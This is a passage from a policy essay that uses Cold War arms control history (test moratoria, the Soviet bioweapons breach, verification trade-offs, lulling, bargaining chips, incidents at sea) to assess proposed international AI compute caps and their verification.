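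No one could have organised such a series in a few weeks. In an estimate completed on 7 September, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (Office of the Historian, 1961), American intelligence agencies thought that Soviet leaders had probably decided in late July to resume testing, but that workers had been preparing the test sites for many months in case. Most of the experts cited in Time's *The Atom* believed that the preparations had taken at least a year. Some also suspected secret underground tests during the moratorium, but Foster writes that neither country had tested since November 1958.

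The United States was much less ready, having dismantled most of its test infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific. In April 1961 Livermore asked to lay cables and install instruments in Nevada, but on 2 May officials in Washington refused because the subject was too sensitive, according to a declassified chronology in an online archive run by ICAAD, a human-rights organisation. The United States still managed an underground test in mid-September, but it did not test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had started.

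President John F. Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had prepared its tests while negotiating, and said of the Soviet leaders that "if they fool us twice, it is our fault". He had reason to feel deceived, but Moscow had broken no treaty. It had not formally accepted a moratorium in 1958, and Eisenhower had declared the American one over at the end of 1959. Khrushchev had promised in 1959 not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, so he broke his word unless French tests counted as Western ones. The Soviet Union prepared in secret, then publicly gave about two days' notice before it resumed testing.

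The tests brought little military gain. The intelligence agencies thought it very unlikely that anything the Soviet Union developed through them would enter service within a few months, soon enough to affect the Berlin crisis. They saw the tests partly as a show of strength. Moscow had already halted troop cuts and raised its defence budget that summer, and the West had not given way. Resuming tests was a striking threat only because testing had stopped, so the moratorium had given Khrushchev another way to frighten people. Burr and Montford agree that the tests added to the tension over Berlin.

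But the moratorium did not cause Khrushchev's quarrel over Berlin, and without it the Soviet Union would probably have tested similar bombs earlier. The pause may have postponed more tests than it prevented. The two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, or about 50 a year if spread over the four years from 1959. The pause also kept the negotiations going, and in 1963 the three governments banned all but underground tests. The moratorium seems to have made one crisis slightly more dangerous without doing lasting harm.

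### The testing moratoria in late 2026

The nuclear powers still rely on voluntary moratoria. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid all nuclear explosions, but it is not in force because nine of the states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. The moratoria have held so far. The last country to openly explode a nuclear weapon was North Korea in 2017, according to *30 years later* (2026) from IPPNW, an international physicians' movement against nuclear war.

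In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume nuclear testing, as Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. Trump accused Russia and China of having tested already, which both countries deny. Early in 2026 his administration specifically accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The test-ban organisation and other seismic networks recorded an event on the day of the alleged explosion, but their data do not show whether it was a nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or an earthquake.

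On-site inspectors might have settled the question soon after the event, but the organisation cannot send any until the treaty enters into force, as Daryl Kimball points out in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). He expects that if the United States tested again, other states would follow. A suspicion that nobody can confirm or refute could therefore end a moratorium that every party had kept.

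Governments are trying to narrow this gap. On 30 September the NNSA, the American nuclear weapons agency, set off a chemical explosion under the Nevada desert to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for Americans and Chinese to visit each other's nuclear sites. In November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised an inspection in Namibia. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, told Kommersant (*«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, 2026) that he was alarmed to see states considering a return to testing.

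### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, but allows work on them for protective or peaceful purposes. It has no inspection system. A country that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

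The Western powers accepted this partly because they thought the weapons were of little use. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, so the United States gave up nothing more by signing. Compliance would also have been hard to check, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can grow anthrax in the same tanks.

Soviet leaders instead expanded their programme in the early 1970s and put much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later estimated that more than 60,000 people had worked on biological weapons across the country. He said that a plant he had run at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in 220 days.

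In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a military laboratory in the city and raised the matter in 1980, but could not prove it. The biologist Matthew Meselson led a team there in 1992 and 1993 and plotted where the victims had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory for about four kilometres, and farm animals had died further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Meselson and his colleagues concluded in *Science* in 1994 that the anthrax had escaped from the laboratory.

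Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992, about seventeen years after the breach began, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it, banned further work and said that military research had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

The Soviet programme began in the 1920s, long before the convention, but its main expansion came just as the convention was taking effect. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history of the programme, attribute much of this expansion to scientists who persuaded Soviet leaders that the country was falling behind in genetics. Many Soviet officials also refused to believe that the Americans had ended their own programme. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that the FBI had encouraged this suspicion by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of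 a secret American programme. If the United States had openly continued its programme, the Soviet Union would have had at least as much reason to expand its own.

The convention probably changed how Soviet officials hid the programme. They had kept it secret before 1972 too, but now they needed a civilian disguise, and the exception for peaceful work gave them one. Mostly, though, the convention failed to stop a programme that Soviet leaders already wanted.

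The Soviet breach does not seem to have brought war closer. Soviet leaders could not threaten anyone with weapons they denied having, and the United States could have answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Discovery of the breach did damage trust in later agreements. Even so, without the convention, the Soviet programme might have been just as large, and the United States might have restarted its own.

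### Why governments keep inspectors out

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why rivals often refuse thorough inspections despite the dangers of secrecy. Inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also show an enemy where a state is weak and which targets to hit. An agreement can work only if the transparency needed to deter cheating is no more than a state can allow without endangering itself. Otherwise, both sides keep arming, even though both would prefer a limit that they could verify safely.

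The test-ban talks show the problem. American negotiators began by asking for 20 inspections a year and later thought eight to ten would be enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet side usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and offered two or three again in late 1962. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In 1961 he had only a few missiles that could reach the United States, but he was threatening the West over Berlin as though he had many. He also had some reason to suspect inspectors. Burr and Montford note that American officials, including Eisenhower, valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

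Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when United Nations inspectors were looking for banned weapons. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. American aircraft had bombed those services a few weeks before the reports.

The trade-off is easier to manage when inspectors can measure one thing without seeing much else. After the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987, Soviet forces still had a permitted missile, the SS-25, that looked like the banned SS-20 from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites this case and argues that AI has no equivalent, because no physical measurement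 can show in advance that a model is dangerous.

Inspecting AI could also expose sensitive information. An inspector with full access to a model could check compliance with almost any rule about it, but could also steal it. A list of data centres would help verify a compute cap, but would also help a rival plan cyberattacks or air strikes. Such attacks are a real concern because some strategists want to deter states from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage their projects.

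### What inspectors could check in AI

Large data centres are hard to hide. The 100,000-chip data centre from the earlier example would need 140 megawatts if each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. That is roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and power lines. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as a government let them in.

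Checking what the chips have been doing is harder. One method is compute accounting, in which the operator records what every chip did and the inspectors repeat a sample of this work on computers that both sides trust. The inspectors then work out whether the unexplained time would have been enough for a forbidden run. In the earlier example, the data centre could reach the cap of 10^26 operations in 29 days, which is 8 per cent of a year. The inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 92 per cent of the year's chip time to rule out a run of that size.

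Other methods would reveal less to a spy. Engineers could wire chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, which takes little traffic between groups, but many groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology.

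Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check compliance that could back each other up:

| Method | What it would involve | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips keep records of their own work | Needs research |
| Network taps | Devices copy the traffic between chips for confidential analysis | Needs research |
| Sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs | Needs research |
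| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Could start soon |
| Intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Already in use |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical methods until engineers have solved many problems. Staff interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty. Scher and Thiergart also conclude that most of the methods they studied need years of research.

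None of this would detect a better algorithm, which may be a few pages of code or an idea in someone's head. Small clusters are also hard to detect, and developers are learning to train one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could combine sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, and that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They recommend tracking chips from the few factories that make them instead of searching for secret buildings. That would work well for new chips, but it would miss many of those already smuggled into China.

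### A hidden cluster a tenth of the size

Suppose two countries agree to a compute cap, and one of them secretly sets up 10,000 chips, a tenth as many as in the large data centre. These would use about 14 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres. The hidden cluster would need 20 months to do what the large one could do in two. If the chance of discovery is 50 per cent a year, the chance of staying hidden for 20 months is 0.5^(20/12), or about 31 per cent.

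The result depends heavily on the size of the cluster and on how good the inspectors and spies are.

| Hidden cluster, as a share of the large one | Time needed | Escapes if the yearly chance of discovery is 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 4 months | 93% | 79% | 46% |
| One fifth | 10 months | 83% | 56% | 15% |
| One tenth | 20 months | 69% | 31% | 2% |
| One twentieth | 40 months | 48% | 10% | under 1% |

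The table doesn't account for larger sites being easier to find, so it makes large clusters look safer for the cheat than they would be. It also leaves out the months of building and buying before the run starts.

An even chance of discovery each year may be too optimistic. The chance would be about 50 per cent if 230 people knew about the project and each had a 0.3 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year. But Biopreparat kept its secrets much better than this would imply. If it employed 20,000 people on average from 1974 until Pasechnik defected in 1989, it produced one senior defector in about 300,000 person-years of work. At that rate, 230 people would have less than a one in a thousand chance of exposing a hidden cluster each year. This comparison understates the chance of discovery, since spies had other clues about the Soviet programme and many of its employees did not know its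 purpose. Even so, it suggests that a country should not rely on whistleblowers alone when its rival is a closed state.

Better algorithms would also help a government that cheats. If algorithms became three times more efficient in a year, a government that waited a year before starting its run would need less than seven months to get the same result. If only the run itself risked discovery, the chance of escaping detection would rise from 31 to 68 per cent. A cluster too small to matter when the parties sign may be large enough two years later, so the size above which clusters are inspected would have to fall over time.

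### How large a lead a cheat could build

In an open race, the hidden cluster would not be much of a threat, because the rival could do the same work ten times faster. It matters under a cap because the rival is not doing that work, but the rival still has its 100,000 chips. If it discovered the secret run after 17 months, it could start its own and finish two months later, a month before the cheating state. The cheating state would finish first only if nobody noticed its run for the first 18 months. If the chance of discovery is 50 per cent each year, the probability of that is about 35 per cent. Even then, its lead would be two months if the rival found out as soon as the model was finished. The lead could be much longer if the model stayed secret, or if the rival had let its ability to train large models decay, as the United States had let its test sites decay by 1961.

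Aarne and Petrie (2025) make a similar argument in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a proposed technology in which a secure processor beside each AI chip lets outsiders verify specific facts about what the chip has done without revealing anything else. If an agreement uses FlexHEGs only for verification, a state that detects a breach can drop its own limits at once. This gives a cheating state less time to build a lead, which reduces the incentive to cheat.

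A simple model of two rivals supports this. A state that keeps the agreement preserves the balance of power, while one that breaks it restarts the race with a better chance of winning but also brings back the risk of a catastrophe, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI. In a simplified version, the present balance is worth 1, winning the race is worth V, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the first to defect wins with probability p, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability r, defecting is worth pV(1 − r). A state should keep the agreement if this is less than 1.

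| Defector's chance of winning | Catastrophe risk needed to deter it, if winning is worth 1.5 | If winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 17% |
| 75% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 26% | 44% |

Aarne and Petrie calculate that a leader with a 75 per cent chance of winning, who values victory at 1.5 times the present balance, would keep the agreement if the race carried a risk of catastrophe above about 10 per cent. Their conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because it depends on how much the leader values victory. If victory were worth twice the present balance, the risk would have to be one in three. But the table also supports their main point. If verification kept a defector's chance of winning down to 60 per cent, a leader would gain nothing by defecting at the lower prize, even if the race were perfectly safe.

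FlexHEGs could also enforce rules directly, by making chips block forbidden training runs, so that no state could suddenly leave the agreement. Aarne and Petrie think this could be more dangerous than an agreement that states can leave quickly, if one side secretly found a way to switch off the controls on its own chips. The other side would be unable to respond even after discovering the breach, because its own chips would still enforce the rules. Letting both sides leave quickly avoids this problem, but the agreement would fail if a few hours of unrestricted computing were enough to win. Aarne and Petrie do not find that plausible at present.

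## Whether agreements create a false sense of security

A state that cheats on a compute cap keeps its lead only until its rival notices, so how long the lead lasts depends largely on how closely the rival is watching. Critics of arms control have long feared that treaties make democracies less watchful and lead them to neglect their defences.

Lulling occurs when an agreement causes a country to reduce its vigilance or defence effort by more than the agreement's real effects justify. Suppose a country would spend 100 on defence without an agreement, and the agreement removes weapons that would have cost 15 to counter. If the country then spends 85, the cut is justified. If it spends 70, the extra 15 is lulling. But if a war-weary legislature would have cut spending to 70 anyway, none of the cut is lulling, because the agreement didn't cause it.

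A state can justifiably spend less on defence when the threat has fallen, as at the end of the Cold War, without having been lulled by an agreement. In *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, Bunn (1990) pointed out that the armies of Eastern Europe would no longer join a Soviet attack on the West. A treaty then nearly finished would also make the Soviet bloc destroy as many as ten weapons of some types for every one NATO gave up. He cited an estimate that the United States could almost halve its defence budget by 2000 if further treaties followed. Someone who thought this too hopeful would be disagreeing with him about the threat.

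Lulling could lead to war in the way deterrence theory describes. Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that, according to this theory, wars start when states fail to build the strength and make the credible threats needed to dissuade a challenger. The usual example is Britain's conciliation of Germany before 1939. Other wars seem to start because each side's preparations frighten the other, as many people think happened in 1914. If two rivals mainly fear each other, they might even be safer if both reduced their efforts. So lulling is most dangerous when one side relaxes and the other is looking for a chance to take advantage.

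### What would count as evidence

Several kinds of record could show lulling, but other things can leave the same traces.

| Evidence | What would suggest lulling | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Spending falls below what officials had planned before the agreement | A recession, or the end of a war |
| Readiness | Crews, test sites or factories decay although officials still call them necessary | Another war that takes the people and money |
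| Intelligence | Agencies move analysts to other work, or leaders ignore their warnings | A new threat elsewhere |
| Opinion polls | People who know about the agreement become less worried about the rival | A real improvement in relations |

The easiest way to check whether an agreement caused a decline in military spending is to look at the timing, since a decline that began before the agreement must have had some other cause. Another way is to compare spending on the forces the agreement covers with spending on those it leaves out. If both fall equally, the agreement is probably not the reason.

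### American budgets after the treaties

*Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987), a Harvard volume, is the main study of the question. It tested common claims about arms control against the history of American agreements, and a chapter by Sean Lynn-Jones dealt with lulling and with the opposite, stimulating effects. The book found that agreements had not led the United States to spend less on defence, and *Foreign Affairs* summed up its evidence on this point as "quite the contrary".

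The book may have favoured treaties because the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned it, but at least one prominent critic of the agreements agrees with it about military spending. Trachtenberg (2021), a former Pentagon official, writes in *Overselling and Underperforming* that the agreements did not reduce military spending, although their supporters had predicted that they would. He thinks they did harm in other ways.

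American defence spending was falling when Nixon signed SALT I, but it had been falling since the late 1960s as the United States withdrew from Vietnam. According to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press), opposition to the war and weak support in Congress for defence spending put pressure on the White House to reach an agreement. These attitudes helped to produce the treaty, so the fall in spending is weak evidence that the treaty created a false sense of security.

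Spending on the forces that SALT covered also paid for much more than extra warheads. During the 1970s, the United States put new missiles in its silos and submarines, and developed a larger land-based missile (the MX), a new submarine, a bomber and a cruise missile (Miller, 1984, *Politics over Promise*).

The talks did hold some spending back. In a conversation the State Department has published, Nixon's aide Alexander Haig told him that new strategic forces could not go into that year's budget during the negotiations. But the talks had hardly lulled the two men into a false sense of security, since both knew what they were postponing and why. Haig expected to revisit the question once he knew what kind of agreement they had.

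A better test is the period from 1981 to 1986, when the United States observed SALT II without having ratified it. US defence spending rose by 34 per cent in those years, from $317 billion to $426 billion, according to Woolf's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (2020). Both sides mostly kept to the treaty's limits, but these did not prevent a large build-up. Ratification might have had a stronger effect on Congress than observance did.

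### What Americans knew about SALT

A treaty can hardly make people feel safe if they have not heard of it. *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* (Platt 1982) reports that in 1977, after more than seven years of talks, about a third of Americans told pollsters they had never heard of SALT. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham 1989), which reviews more than 500 opinion surveys, reports that in January 1979 only 23 per cent could name the two countries taking part. That share had risen to 47 per cent by 1986, but in one survey before the 1987 missile treaty, only 43 per cent knew that the two countries had ever concluded an arms control treaty.

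Graham found that public awareness of weapons was generally about twice as high as awareness of treaties. More than 80 per cent of people had heard of the neutron bomb and the MX missile. If what people knew affected the public mood at all, it probably caused more alarm than comfort.

Americans became more alarmed about defence during the 1970s. The share who thought the country spent too little on it rose from 8 per cent in 1969 to 32 per cent in 1978 and 51 per cent in 1981. Opponents of SALT II warned that ratifying it would make the country complacent and prevent Congress from agreeing to compete with the Soviet Union, while support for the treaty fell from 72 per cent in April 1979 to 43 per cent that September. Platt attributes the change in attitudes partly to fading memories of Vietnam, and partly to Soviet behaviour and campaigners' warnings of American weakness. Americans might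 have become alarmed sooner without SALT, but there is no sign of that in the polls.

The polls do not rule out lulling. Around 1980, 58 per cent could say what the SALT talks were for, although only about a third could say who was negotiating. A vague idea that the leaders were talking may have been enough to reassure some people. More important, the public does not set budgets. Graham estimates that fewer than one American in ten follows these issues closely, that opinion within this group changes quickly, and that officials often mistake its views for those of the whole country. If lulling happens, it may well happen in this group, where it would barely show up in a national poll.

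### Neglected weapons and overlooked violations

Critics who say that agreements led democracies to neglect their forces point mainly to two periods. The first is the interwar years, when Britain and the United States built less than the naval treaties allowed. Hopes for another treaty may have contributed, but the neglect began too early for treaties to be the main cause. Congress was already cutting naval spending before the 1922 treaty, and in August 1919 the British cabinet told its armed forces to assume there would be no great war for ten years. It kept renewing that assumption until 1932.

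The second period began in 1991. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that the United States delayed, reduced or stopped its programmes to modernise nuclear weapons as soon as the Cold War ended, and that none of its adversaries did the same. Trachtenberg adds that the United States cut its stockpile by more than 75 per cent and put off replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers until they were all ageing at the same time.

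There is good evidence that attention declined too. In 2007 an American bomber crew flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country without knowing that the warheads were real. A Pentagon review the following year, quoted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021), found a "lack of interest in and attention to the nuclear mission" throughout the Defense Department.

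This comes close to what lulling would look like, but treaties are a weak explanation for it. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and by 2007 the armed forces were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Dodge herself attributes the West's large military reductions to a belief that trade would make Russia and China more liberal and less hostile. If she is right, Washington had a false sense of security, but it came from that belief. Washington would probably have felt about as secure without the treaties of the 1990s, though they may have made the cuts easier to defend.

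The charge about violations is harder to dismiss. In a foreword to Dodge's study, Keith Payne, a co-founder of the institute that published it, argues that officials who value the process of arms control are reluctant to act on violations for fear of ending it. The Reagan administration did not show this reluctance. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* counts seven alleged Soviet violations in a White House report of 1984, thirteen in 1985 and eighteen in 1986. In 1988 a team of outside experts judged all but one of these allegations inaccurate, ambiguous or no longer relevant. They were too generous to Moscow, because the White House had accused the Soviet Union of keeping biological weapons, and Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had kept them.

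Payne's argument fits a later case better. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, but stayed in the treaty until 2019. American intelligence had found the missile, but governments had reasons to wait, including allies' wish to save the treaty and the hope that Russia would return to compliance. Still, a violator gains just as much time when its rival sees the breach and hesitates as when its rival misses it.

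### Bargaining chips and side payments

Agreements can also increase armament without making anyone feel safer. A government may develop or keep a weapon partly to trade it away in negotiations, which is called a bargaining chip. A leader may also promise the armed forces or legislators something in return for supporting a treaty, often a weapon that the treaty does not limit. This is called a side payment.

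The Safeguard missile defence system survived partly as a bargaining chip. In August 1969 the Vice-President cast the deciding vote against a Senate attempt to cut off its funding. The next year the Nixon administration argued that it needed something to trade, and Safeguard survived again. The United States built one site in North Dakota, which the ABM Treaty permitted, and closed it soon after it began operating. Woolf doubts that the system did much to produce the treaty. Soviet leaders could see how little support Safeguard had in Congress, and they may have wanted limits for their own reasons.

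The American missiles that arrived in Europe in 1983 are the best evidence that weapons can work as bargaining chips. Four years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy them, along with about 1,750 Soviet missiles. But the arrival of the American missiles first drove the Soviet negotiators away from the talks, and Woolf thinks the rise of Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, mattered at least as much as the missiles.

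The MX missile shows how a weapon deployed partly as a bargaining chip can end up as a lasting part of the arsenal. It carried ten warheads, and the United States could not find an affordable way to protect it from attack. In 1983 a presidential commission recommended putting it in silos anyway, partly because it might be useful in bargaining. Having so many warheads on a vulnerable missile made attacking first more attractive. Woolf finds no evidence that the Reagan administration planned to give the missile up, and the 1991 treaty did not restrain it. The United States and Russia agreed to eliminate land-based missiles with multiple warheads only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

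Officials openly made their support for SALT I conditional on new weapons. In a conversation published among the State Department's records, Secretary of State Rogers told Nixon that Defense Secretary Laird could not support ratification unless he got what he wanted on the B-1 bomber and the Trident submarine. Arms Control Wonk (2012) adds cruise missiles to Laird's demands and quotes his warning to senators that "peace cannot be bought cheaply". Miller reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff made a similar demand for a broad programme of new strategic weapons. In a later budget, Nixon requested $1.3 billion to speed up Trident, and Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* estimated that each submarine would eventually cost the same amount. By then the administration was also presenting new weapons as bargaining chips for the next round of talks.

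Much the same had happened after the 1963 test ban. Scoville (1977) notes that American and Soviet testing moved underground and sped up, partly because President Kennedy had to allow extensive underground tests to win support for the treaty.

New START, which the Senate approved in December 2010, came with the largest spending plans. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. In May 2010 the Obama administration told Congress that it planned to spend about $80 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain warheads, and more than $100 billion on missiles, submarines and bombers. In November, while seeking Republican votes, it raised the $80 billion figure to about $85 billion.

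Most of that money cannot count as an effect of the treaty, because the weapons were old and any president would have had to replace many of them. The $5 billion added while the treaty awaited a vote is a better measure of its effect, though the promise may also have made the rest of the money harder to cut later. The case fits poorly with the view that treaties cause neglect, since the Senate used a treaty to secure a commitment to modernise after nearly twenty years of low spending.

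The Pentagon already wanted Trident submarines and the B-1 bomber before SALT I, and promises of weapons in return for supporting a treaty do not always last. President Carter cancelled the B-1, and Reagan revived it. Whether such promises make war more likely depends on which weapons are built. Trident submarines are hard to find, so they gave neither side much reason to strike first, whereas ten-warhead missiles in vulnerable silos did give them reason to.

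An AI agreement might need similar deals. A president who wanted Congress to accept a compute cap could promise the armed forces more autonomous drones, or more chips for running finished models. AI advances developed for use in bargaining would be harder to give up than missiles. The United States could destroy its missiles in Europe while Soviet inspectors watched, but engineers who had developed a better training method would still know how it worked after their country agreed to give it up.

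### A human-control pledge that nobody can check

The understandings that the United States and China have reached on human control of weapons could create a false sense of security by making leaders too confident. They are unlikely to lead to cuts in defence spending, because they offer few savings. But an American president who believes that no Chinese drone will attack without a person's involvement might send ships closer to Taiwan in a crisis, or put off work on defences against a sudden automated attack. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could at least count each other's missile silos. Neither the United States nor China can look inside the other's command systems, and a weapon that waits for human approval can look the same from outside as one that does not.

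Leaders may also become too confident about their own forces. Suppose one officer has to approve every target an AI system proposes. If the system proposes 240 targets in an eight-hour shift, the officer has two minutes for each. If a faster system proposes 2,400, the officer has twelve seconds for each, which is barely enough to read the entry. If one proposal in fifty is wrong, an officer who approved everything would be right 98 per cent of the time and would have little reason to suspect a problem, but the number of wrong targets approved would rise from about five a shift to 48. A human would still have been involved in every decision, as the Shenzhen understanding seems to require.

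A government could check whether officers are exercising control or just signing forms by tracking how long they take over each approval and how often they refuse. It could also plant known errors in exercises and count how many each officer catches. An officer who catches only two out of twenty is approving decisions without properly checking them.

In broader policy, the clearest sign of a false sense of security would be a document that cites the agreement as a reason to cancel or postpone work officials had previously called necessary, such as testing command systems for faults or tracking how China's army uses AI. Intelligence agencies might reassign analysts who study Chinese military AI but keep those who study Chinese missiles, which the agreement does not cover. Officials might also choose not to act on reports of a breach, or respond to calls for stricter rules on autonomous weapons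 by saying that the two presidents have already dealt with the matter.

None of these signs has appeared in public, though the Shenzhen understanding is only weeks old and most of the relevant records are secret. Washington was still tightening its limits on chips that same week, so it was still worried about its rival. This is weaker evidence of whether the people approving a machine's decisions will have time to disagree with it.

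## Whether having no agreement would be worse

Rivals that sign nothing can still race in secret, misjudge each other and drift into a dangerous imbalance. Supporters of partial agreements think even a narrow one can reduce these dangers. It may prevent accidents, slow a shift in power that could provoke a war, show each side what the other is doing, and allow time to negotiate a fuller agreement. The Cold War provides a case to test each claim.

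### Collisions at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, cut across each other's bows and aimed guns at each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American carrier. Either navy might have mistaken such an accident for an attack.

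On 25 May 1972, the day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, banned them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships, and gave them signals for announcing what they were about to do. It did not limit ships or weapons. The navies raised incidents with each other through their attachés, and officers met every year to review the complaints.

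In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, judged that incidents between American and Soviet forces at sea were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s, before the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement took effect. Some still occurred. During the Middle East crisis of October 1973, Soviet forces practised attacks on American carriers in the Mediterranean. The agreement also did not cover submerged submarines, which continued to trail and occasionally collide with each other. They had done so before 1972, so the agreement did not shift the rivalry from surface ships to submarines.

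Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, credits such arrangements with keeping accidents and conflicts from becoming nuclear crises. This is hard to prove, because none of the collisions before 1972 had led to war either. Still, the agreement made accidents rarer without weakening either navy, so even a small benefit made it worthwhile.

Such channels work only if both sides use them. The United States and China have had a forum for discussing safety at sea since 1998 and rules for encounters between their ships since 2014. But after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

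### The West German bomb

The 1963 test ban is better evidence that a partial agreement can remove a possible cause of war. Cameron draws on research by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who traced the Berlin crises partly to Soviet fears that a West Germany with nuclear weapons might try to overturn the division of the country. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's Secretary of State, thought the Soviets might consider a West German move towards an independent nuclear force a "casus belli", or cause for war. In Powell's terms, West Germany would have been the rising state and the Soviet Union the declining one.

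The treaty forbade tests in the atmosphere, which made it much harder for a country without nuclear weapons to develop them. It also came with an unwritten bargain. If West Germany stayed without nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone, and the United States would keep a large force in West Germany more or less permanently.

The treaty itself probably lowered the risk of war, though nobody can say by how much. Scholars still disagree about whether West Germany wanted the bomb. Khrushchev had already given up on confrontation after the Cuban missile crisis, and American troops gave West Germany a strong reason to comply. Without a test ban, the superpowers might have settled the matter in some other way. But they had failed to do so in 1961, when Kennedy considered a similar trade but was unwilling to confront the West Germans directly. The test ban restricted every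 signatory, which let the superpowers restrain West Germany without singling it out.

The treaty did not slow the competition between the superpowers. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that it could even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing, which the treaty allowed.

### From one treaty to the next

The test ban also began a series of agreements that included the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and SALT I in 1972. In Cameron's account, all three helped the superpowers contain threats to a balance of power that suited them both, and American officials learned over years of diplomacy that Moscow shared many of their fears.

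Each later treaty also had its own causes. China's first nuclear test in October 1964 convinced Washington that even a poor country could build a bomb. The superpowers compromised on non-proliferation only in the second half of 1966, after further signs that India was moving towards a weapon. The United States dropped a plan for a jointly crewed NATO fleet with nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union stopped pressing for a ban on training allies to deliver American nuclear weapons. The White House sped up the SALT talks when it had made no progress on Vietnam and little yet on China, and badly needed a diplomatic success. The test ban may have made these negotiations easier, but China's bomb and the Vietnam War would have given the superpowers reasons to negotiate even without it.

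Partial agreements can also take far longer to expand than their negotiators expect. A treaty against all nuclear tests was not finished until 1996, 33 years after the partial ban, and it is still not in force. SALT I was supposed to give way to a fuller treaty within five years, but START, the first treaty to make deep cuts in long-range nuclear weapons, came 19 years after SALT I. Wolfsthal points out that START also covered the warheads that SALT I had left unlimited, by counting a specific number for each missile. By then the two countries had added thousands of warheads. An interim agreement on AI that depended on a quick successor would be risky.

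### What inspectors and aircraft reveal

Agreements can also supply information. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, give the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The flights helped the United States respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014. Washington could share the findings with allies and adversaries without revealing its own intelligence sources. The flights remained useful even though Washington had complained about Russia's compliance since at least 2010.

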